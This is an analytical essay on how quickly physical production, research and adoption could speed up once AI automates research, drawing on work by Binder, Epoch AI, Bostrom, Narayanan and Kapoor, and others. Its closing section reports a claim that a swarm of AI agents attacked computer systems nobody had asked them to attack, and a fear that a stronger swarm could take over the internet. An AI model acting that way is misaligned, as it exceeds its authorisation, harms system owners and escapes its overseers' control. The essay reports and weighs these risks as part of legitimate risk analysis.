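Adding AI researchers does not by itself give laboratories more microscopes or other equipment. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more factories, robots and power plants with little human labour. It could relieve equipment shortages in every field and supply AI with more chips and electricity. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to build more machines would be enough to raise economic growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

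Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors and giving them advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Ordinary workers might become about twice as productive and ordinary firms three times as productive, and former office workers might double the manual workforce.

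Tenfold looks too high to me. The best firms are better partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying these gains counts some advantages twice. Adding workers also achieves little in a factory whose machines are already busy.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. American manufacturers produce about half as much value each year as their buildings and equipment are worth. If all of that value went into new factories and machines, their stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this to a year or less, although their appendix ends with the vaguer estimate of "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

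Growth would then speed up as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. This range seems reasonable given the history of solar power. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of solar power has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price halved with roughly every two doublings of capacity. If the first doubling of robots took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, there would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years.

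The last stage is nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which need about six weeks. This stage can't supply the equipment for inventing molecular manufacturing, because it can't begin until molecular manufacturing has been invented.

Laboratories might not need a full industrial explosion to get much more equipment. Rich countries spend roughly 3 per cent of their output on research and development, and only part of that on equipment, so a society could divert enough money to buy ten times as much equipment. But few firms know how to make electron microscopes, and they would struggle to grow tenfold quickly.

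### Binder's estimates

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction time. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because new factories would have no workers. An automated economy could build robots to staff them, so it could reinvest nearly all its output.

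Today's economy has few robots, so total output would take several years to double the first time. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how fast a better power system could grow. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to generate as much energy as it took to make. That time limits how fast panels can power the production of more panels. Solar farms now need about a year, largely because their panels contain enough material to survive outdoors for decades.

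Binder's solar panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It has to last only one year. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. With batteries to store power overnight and cables to send it 1,000 kilometres, this rises to about ten days. Including the factories and the time to build them, the system could double in about 16 days. Across four designs, Binder estimates doubling times between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds twelve days of delay.

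Nobody has built such a system. It requires a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Its battery catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

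Even if the power system doubled in weeks, the economy might not grow that fast. In one version of Binder's model, with present-day technology and factories running at emergency levels, the economy could double about every seven months. Free energy would shorten this only to about five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, but finds them harder to analyse from basic physics.

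In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. A forum member who reposted the interview commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. I think this criticism is right about the solar calculation, which gives an upper limit on growth, but a bit harsh on the economic tables, which describe production methods that people already use.

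### Robots that break down

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of somebody who costs $30 an hour. Reliability matters as much as price, because a robot that wore out after a month would earn only about $22,000, less than it cost.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, disagree about how soon AI will be able to maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. One of their main disagreements is about robot hardware. Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough and expects frequent repairs to make many robots uneconomic. Cotra thinks that control software holds back today's humanoid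 robots more than their bodies do.

Lee's best evidence comes from real companies. Six years before the conversation, he thought Starship's sidewalk delivery robots would soon be everywhere, because they were simple and already worked. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Better AI might reduce the need for human labour, but it would make parts such as wheels last longer only if it also designed better ones.

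Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra imagines production doubling every year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes just over 13 doublings, or about 13 years, which is well within Lee's range. Their forecasts differ so much largely because they disagree about whether a fully capable prototype exists yet. Binder expects a much faster build-up after AGI, to tens of millions of robots within a few years, because investors would put so much money into it.

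Supply chains are another problem. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that workers freed from other tasks can take over the remaining ones. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and that many jobs rely on knowledge nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that capable AI could learn much of the rest by trial and error.

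Laboratories could benefit from AI long before it can manage without people. Lee thinks AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. That guidance could be enough to help a biology laboratory that is short of skilled technicians.

### Which fields would speed up first

The dates below are rough guesses, counted from the day AI can do most research.

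| Field | What it has to wait for | First large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | Very little, if computers can check the work | Within a year |
| Chip design and protein design | A share of the available chips, and some laboratory tests | 1 to 2 years |
| Laboratory biology and new materials | More equipment and people or robots to run it | 2 to 5 years |
| Chip manufacturing and robots | New factories and the machines to fill them | 3 to 10 years |
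| New medicines | Trials in patients | 3 to 7 years |
| Molecular manufacturing | Several generations of new tools | 2 years to several decades, if ever |

Software would speed up several years before drug development, and patients who needed new drugs would notice the delay. A historian writing in 2150 might still say that all these fields took off at once.

AI progress could come in two waves. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for greater chip production. These figures are judgements, but they imply that the slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating. Software might therefore improve very quickly for a year or two, stall for lack of chips, and speed up again when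 new factories opened.

Fields that start later would have better tools. Suppose a drug programme that begins immediately takes 6.4 years, but one that begins two years later takes only 3.4 because methods for choosing drugs and measuring their effects have improved. The second programme would finish a year before the first. Some companies might do better to wait, but if they all waited, nobody would collect the patient data needed to improve those methods.

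Molecular manufacturing is the technology most likely to change this order. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might skip the slow build-up of ordinary robots by directing laboratory work towards small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If that happened early, chip factories and laboratories could grow much faster than the table suggests. But laboratories would first have to develop those machines with today's instruments.

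## What can be said about technologies not yet invented

Cotra also expects that, once research is automated, a vast population of superhuman AI agents will design still more powerful successors and, within a year or two, develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In July 2026 Epoch AI quoted this claim as an example of a gap in the debate, in which writers argue at length about how capable AI will become but hardly ever estimate how hard a particular technology is to develop. A nuclear weapon is much harder to make than an axe, and such differences will still matter unless AI can do more or less anything.

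The latest evidence is mostly about AI's capability. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Even if she is right, nobody can work out from a faster rise in test scores how many experiments it would take to develop a starship.

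How much anyone can say depends on the technology. Some, like Drexler's factory, exist as detailed designs that nobody has built. Others would reproduce abilities found in nature, such as regrowing a lost limb, that engineers can't yet match. Some future inventions are things nobody has thought of, so arguments about them have to be much more general.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a technology, define it precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. They might assume, for example, that each AI system can replace a remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip. They could also specify how many systems there are, how fast they think and what robots they control, and then vary these assumptions to see which ones matter.

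The definition of a technology alone can change the answer enormously. The table shows the minimum energy needed to accelerate four craft that might all loosely count as near-light-speed spacecraft. The energy is given as the time the world would take to generate it at the average electricity output of about 3.5 terawatts.

| Mass of craft | Speed | World electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 20 per cent of light speed | Half a second |
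| 1 kilogram | 50 per cent of light speed | A little over an hour |
| 1 tonne | 99 per cent of light speed | 5 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 99 per cent of light speed | 5,000 years |

Today's power stations could supply enough energy to launch the gram or the kilogram. Launching the thousand-tonne ship within two years would take about 2,500 times the present supply, so the forecast would depend on how quickly power generation could grow, which Binder has tried to estimate. The probe in Epoch AI's example is harder in other ways, because it must land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies.

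Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker than a superintelligence, in response to the common objection that people can't model one, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Suppose a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular manufacturing in twelve years. A billion smarter systems with the same laboratories could follow the same plan, so they would need twelve years at most. If the smarter systems used so much computing power that only a few could run, their owners could go back to the expert-level ones.

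Estimating how long expert-level systems would need gives a maximum time for smarter ones, but no minimum. If expert-level systems needed 200 years, smarter ones might still find a plan that took five. Epoch AI thinks even the 200-year result would be useful, because people could then argue about which superhuman ability would make a faster plan possible. A minimum would have to come from steps that no plan can avoid. If expert-level systems needed twelve years, and three of those were unavoidable waiting, any stronger AI would need between three and twelve years. But it is very hard to prove that a step is unavoidable.

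### The record of exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it. Epoch AI wants more of this work, with explicit assumptions about AI added, and points to some past successes.

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed a rocket gains:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

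Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen burning with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a rocket that weighs one tonne when empty must weigh about 13 tonnes at launch, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. The same rocket burning gunpowder, with an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, would have to weigh about 73,000 tonnes. Tsiolkovsky published the equation behind these estimates 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

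His equation also shows that chemical rockets can't approach the speed of light. For a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen to bring one tonne to a tenth of light speed, its starting mass in tonnes would have to be a number with almost 3,000 digits. But conclusions like this depend on the fuel. Chemists later developed much better solid fuels than gunpowder, and rockets using only solid fuel have launched satellites since the 1960s.

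Arthur C. Clarke, later a famous science-fiction writer, proposed in 1945 that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television around the world. At an altitude of about 36,000 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. The first such satellite came about 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he imagined crewed space stations, and engineers instead built satellites with nobody on board.

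Both men relied on a few laws that physicists had tested thoroughly. A molecular factory would depend on many reactions that nobody has tried, so the two men's success only mildly supports Drexler's case.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Epoch AI calls this example striking, but it can't yet count as a success, because nobody has built any of the main parts. If a plan has five untried parts, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of working, and needs all five, it has only about a one in three chance of working, and a machine that copies itself out of rock would have far more untried parts than that.

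Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make a point and that a full record, including the failures, might be far less encouraging. Tsiolkovsky spent years on designs for metal airships, which few people now remember. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill designed rotating space colonies for thousands of people and thought the first could be ready before 2000. No law of physics forbids them, but nobody has built one. A fairer test would be to count how many of the detailed proposals in an old engineering journal became real. If ten of 200 proposals did, the success rate would be 5 per cent, even if popular histories mentioned only those ten.

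Epoch AI also says that the record of futurists' forecasts "really doesn't look so bad", but the assessment depends heavily on who does the scoring. Kurzweil rated 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as correct, while volunteers who scored a set of them for Armstrong judged only about 42 per cent true or weakly true.

Exploratory engineering is easier than forecasting because it only requires finding a plausible route to a technology. That route doesn't show when the technology will arrive. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, for example, would have been just as correct if the first rocket had reached space in 2003.

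### Capabilities that nature demonstrates

Living things do some things that engineers and doctors can't yet, which proves that physics allows them. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at room temperature and ordinary pressure, while factories need several hundred degrees and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

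A living example is stronger proof that a technology is possible than any design on paper, but we can't use it to predict when people will build the technology. Birds had always shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, yet inventors who copied their flapping wings failed. Even knowing the structure of the living example may not be enough to reproduce what it does. In the early 1990s, biologists worked out the structure of the enzyme that bacteria use to fix nitrogen, but industry still has no substitute that works under such mild conditions.

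The example also has to match the goal. A bowhead whale has its protective genes from before birth, so its long life doesn't show that doctors could add a century to the life of a 60-year-old. Epoch AI similarly objects to comparing automated industry to fruit flies. Nobody knows whether the comparison holds for AI, and a sceptic can always choose an animal that reproduces more slowly.

### Inventions nobody has thought of

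MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. Their list of developments from 1925 to 2025 suggests how much a forecaster might miss. A well-read person in 1925 could have described some of them, because Tsiolkovsky had published his rocket equation and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But nobody could have described DNA fingerprinting, because biologists didn't yet know that genes consist of DNA.

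AI might find some unforeseen inventions very quickly. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, appeared in the 1970s. It required only mathematics, so someone could have thought of it decades earlier. A large population of AI researchers might come up with many more ideas of this kind.

Nuclear fission is a harder case. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium nuclei might break into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, when an experiment with uranium gave a result they couldn't otherwise explain. Better thinkers might have followed up Noddack's idea at once, but they would still have needed the experiment. A weapon can quickly follow such an unexpected discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had gone ten times as fast, the first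 atomic bomb test would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of fission.

A statistical method can roughly estimate how much remains undiscovered. I. J. Good, who introduced the concept of an intelligence explosion, developed the method from an idea of Turing's. The share of items in a sample whose kind has appeared only once is roughly the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. If 1,000 research teams each produce one invention, and 300 of these are made by no other team, the next team has about a 30 per cent chance of producing something new. This works only if the next team searches in the same way as the others, which superhuman AI probably wouldn't.

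### Limits on any intelligence

Physical laws also apply to inventions that nobody has described. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would restrict even a superintelligence.

| Limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take as long as they take, unless someone can simulate them accurately |
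| Physical manipulation | Building things costs time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be unattainable |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems need impractically many steps as they get larger |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

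These limits occasionally settle a practical question. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so people on Earth would have to wait at least about eight and a half years after launch to learn whether a probe had arrived there and copied itself. They could therefore build and launch such a probe within Cotra's year or two, but they couldn't find out in that time whether it had worked.

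More often, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, we can't tell from the limits whether a concrete goal such as curing ageing is possible. Computational complexity theory, for example, places finding a protein's best fold, even in very simplified models, in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet real proteins fold by themselves, often in less than a second, and AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes well. The mathematical result is about the worst cases, whereas evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

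Any set of data also limits how much anyone can learn from it. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal learner called AIXI, which starts with every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates the weights after each observation. No other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds, if simpler worlds count for more. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the full calculation. But if two theories fitted every observation so far, even AIXI could only favour the simpler one, which might be wrong, and would need an experiment to tell them apart.

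A civilisation that kept developing until it came close to all these limits would reach technological maturity. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

Technological maturity is a useful concept because people can estimate some of its features without knowing the route to it. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Humanity's power use would have to double about 44 times to match it, which would take 44 years at one doubling a year but about 1,500 years at 2 per cent annual growth. A century of 2 per cent growth, compressed into a decade, would provide fewer than three of those doublings, so even a very successful technology explosion could end far short of maturity. A civilisation might also find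 it hard to tell whether it had reached maturity or had only run out of ideas.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. In reality a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists didn't know this before they studied the problem. Bostrom argues that if bombs had been easy to make, civilisation would probably have ended, because among billions of people a few would have wanted to use them. He leaves open whether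 any technology not yet invented would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invents it.

The long record of inventions without a black ball offers only limited comfort. If none of 1,000 major inventions has been a black ball, and each had the same independent chance of being one, that chance is probably below 0.3 per cent. But a chance of 0.1 per cent would also fit the record well, and it would mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 major inventions.

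The record is some evidence about black balls, because people could survive one and notice it. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, and most people would survive that. If black balls always killed everyone, the record would prove nothing, because nobody would be left to notice one.

Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn is less convincing, because researchers choose where to look and can sometimes recognise a danger in advance, as the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria did. The danger of a technology also depends on what other technologies exist. An easily made virus would be much more dangerous before broad vaccines were developed than after, so the order in which technologies are invented matters. Bostrom accepts this when he recommends developing protective technologies first.

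Faster invention adds to the danger when protection takes a fixed time. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build, a tenfold acceleration means ten times as many inventions before it opens. Speed doesn't change how many possible technologies are catastrophic. If the risk depended only on the inventions themselves, 1,000 of them would be equally dangerous over ten years or a hundred.

### What AI researchers expect

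The most relevant survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It asked researchers how likely it was that technological progress worldwide would speed up greatly, for example tenfold, once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the same medians for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although AI changed enormously over that time.

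AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 per cent. Only 298 of them answered the question about technological progress, because each participant saw a random selection of questions. The respondents were AI experts, and few of them would know much about clinical trials or rocket engines.

Another 299 people judged an argument much like the one for a technology explosion. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely.

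The condition in the tenfold question is more demanding than AGI. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also run laboratories and build factories, so much of the physical bottleneck would already be gone. Someone who gave a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold speedup under that condition might give a lower chance for AI that could do only intellectual work. Two years at ten times the normal rate would also bring only twenty years of ordinary progress, so even someone confident of the speedup need not expect starships in that time.

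Answers also depend heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116.

AI Impacts published another round of its survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers collected the answers in December 2024, about 10 per cent of those invited responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. The forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task moved earlier, to 2042. Neither this article nor SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* mentions the tenfold question, so it is unclear whether the new round repeated it.

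Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that a panel questioned in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier. The panel used a scale that measures how much a technology changes society, not how quickly other technologies arrive, and that ranks credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 97.6 per cent of the 250 people OpenAI surveyed expected AI to bring forward an important discovery that would otherwise take ten years. That percentage includes anyone who expected the discovery to come sooner, whether by a month or by nine years.

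## Regulation, adoption and the speed of human decisions

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but doctors didn't treat an infected patient with the purified drug until 1941, and the American public couldn't buy it until 1945. Turning the discovery into a working drug took thirteen years, and making enough for wide use took another four. If AI had sped up the first step tenfold but not the second, the whole process would have taken a little over five years instead of seventeen, which is only about three times as fast.

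A burst of discovery could also create a backlog. If ten new treatments for the same disease arrived in one year, they would compete for factories and trained staff, and doctors would have to learn when to use each one.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the speed of adoption to determine how quickly AI changes society. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that its effects will be profound but slow, as electricity's were. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

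In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. The first is a new method, such as a language model, and the second is a product that uses it, such as a code editor. The third is early adoption, when individuals start making simple apps with the editor. In the fourth, organisations and laws adapt, and he expects the full effects to take decades.

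In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because better AI can't remove obstacles outside the technology itself. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They add that competition can cancel out the gains from AI in fields such as law and scientific research. If every scientist used AI to write ten grant applications instead of one, the same budget would still fund the same number of projects.

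One reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but a capable AI system could rewrite a company's software, train the staff and fill in the regulator's forms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and that this has probably made adoption slightly faster. But people who have access to a capability may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

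That example also supports the opposing view, because a change in the product quickly removed much of a barrier that had lasted nearly a year. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which can switch to the reasoning model automatically, use of reasoning rose sharply.

Another reply is that a few early users could matter more than everyone else. The online essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI isn't normal even though its effects may be gradual at first. A company that uses AI to develop better AI counts as only one firm in a survey, as does a drug company with automated laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for daily life than for research inside AI companies. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though they don't expect that to lead to superintelligence.

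### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has regularly asked a large sample of firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". About 4 per cent said yes in autumn 2023 and about 10 per cent in autumn 2025. The bureau then started asking about AI in any business function, which includes work such as marketing and accounting. By the end of 2025 the figure was about 18 per cent, and most of that jump must have come from the new wording.

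The consulting firm McKinsey reported a much higher figure in 2025, with 88 per cent of the people it surveyed saying their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Many of McKinsey's respondents worked for large companies, whereas most American firms are small. Neither survey measures how much of the work AI does.

Survey figures for doctors also combine minor uses of AI with more significant ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent a year earlier. Much stronger models have been released since, so these figures are weaker evidence of how slowly doctors' habits will change now than of how slowly they changed then.

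### Approving medicines and building data centres

Countries regulate medicines because untested ones have killed people. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that drugs work.

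The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of an application, or eight months for priority drugs. In June 2025 it announced that it would give some companies vouchers for a decision in one to two months. If a drug such as rentosertib takes eight years from its first human trial to approval, cutting ten months from the review would shorten that time by about a tenth.

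The rules on evidence affect the timetable more, because they determine which trials a company has to run. The FDA traditionally expected two large trials, but early in 2026 its leaders said that one trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough. Suppose an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, and therefore a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent trials. If AI sent 1,000 such drugs into final trials, about 25 would pass a single trial, but probably none or one would pass two. The second trial therefore becomes more valuable as AI produces more candidates, unless AI also gets better at screening out ineffective ones.

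Data-centre rules protect neighbours from noise and pollution, and other electricity customers from paying for new power lines. Construction can be very quick. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first large cluster of chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines for electricity, and residents complained about the pollution. A grid connection can take much longer. That year the main electricity company in northern Virginia warned that large data centres might have to wait up to seven years for one.

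President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centres. In the November 2026 elections, however, local voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Landes puts the number at about 33 out of roughly 45 in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, and reports that voters cared mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

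Faster drug approval helps only medicine, whereas a shortage of data centres would slow every field that relies on AI. People who vote against a data centre because of its noise could therefore slow research on cancer or batteries, though companies may build it somewhere else.

### A tenth of the time

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pressure on decision-makers by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a very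 different and far riskier course.

The example exaggerates how much crises would shorten. Faster invention wouldn't make ships cross the Atlantic in a day, so a real crisis might still last 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that people wouldn't speed up along with technology, so they also imagine technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If ten times as many new weapons appeared each year, leaders would have on average a tenth of the time to understand each one, even if crises were no shorter.

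Legislatures have the same problem over longer periods. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those 40 months would bring 33 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

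AI advisers could reduce some of the delay in human decisions. In 1962 the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Software could now do this in seconds. AI could also draft options, forecast their consequences and check claims. It might also help people change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

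But Kennedy's advisers needed time to persuade one another. Many favoured air strikes at first and supported a naval blockade only after days of argument. An AI system that produced the case for a blockade in one minute would still have had to convince them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect leaders to have trouble choosing between AI systems that give conflicting advice, and they think people may become more stubborn once they know how persuasive AI can be.

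A leader could skip the discussion by letting AI decide, but would lose control of exactly those decisions that seemed most urgent.

### When a weapon arrives before its defence

Faster research can also change the order in which technologies arrive. A dangerous virus might take ten years of research to design, and a broad vaccine five years of research followed by three years of trials and factory building. At the ordinary pace, the vaccine is ready two years before the virus. If AI makes only the research ten times as fast, the virus arrives after one year and the vaccine after three and a half, leaving the world without protection for two and a half years.

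Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies first is part of a policy he calls differential technology development, which also includes slowing down dangerous ones. In the example, even instant vaccine research would save only another six months, and the vaccine would still come two years too late. Starting the slow steps early would help more. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to detect new pathogens, and installing lamps whose far-ultraviolet light kills germs indoors. These measures work against many kinds of germ, so they can be prepared without knowing which virus will come first.

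It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Its rivals, expecting this, might strike before the defence was ready. Better surveillance could help catch terrorists, but it could also help a dictator find dissidents. Vaccine researchers sometimes have to study the features that make a virus dangerous.

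Slowing a dangerous technology also does little good if others keep developing it. *ai is not normal technology* warns the West against slowing its defences while adversaries speed up their offensive capabilities. This is a serious objection to holding technologies back, but not to installing lamps or stockpiling masks, which a country can do without anyone else's agreement.

### Proposals to slow AI

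By 2026, some of the people building AI wanted to slow its development. In July, employees of AI companies wrote a letter about the pace of development. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

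Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each AI company, with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Companies would still train new models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

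Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the speed of development, because they think risks arise when people deploy AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents is evidence against this, since it happened while the company was still evaluating the agents.

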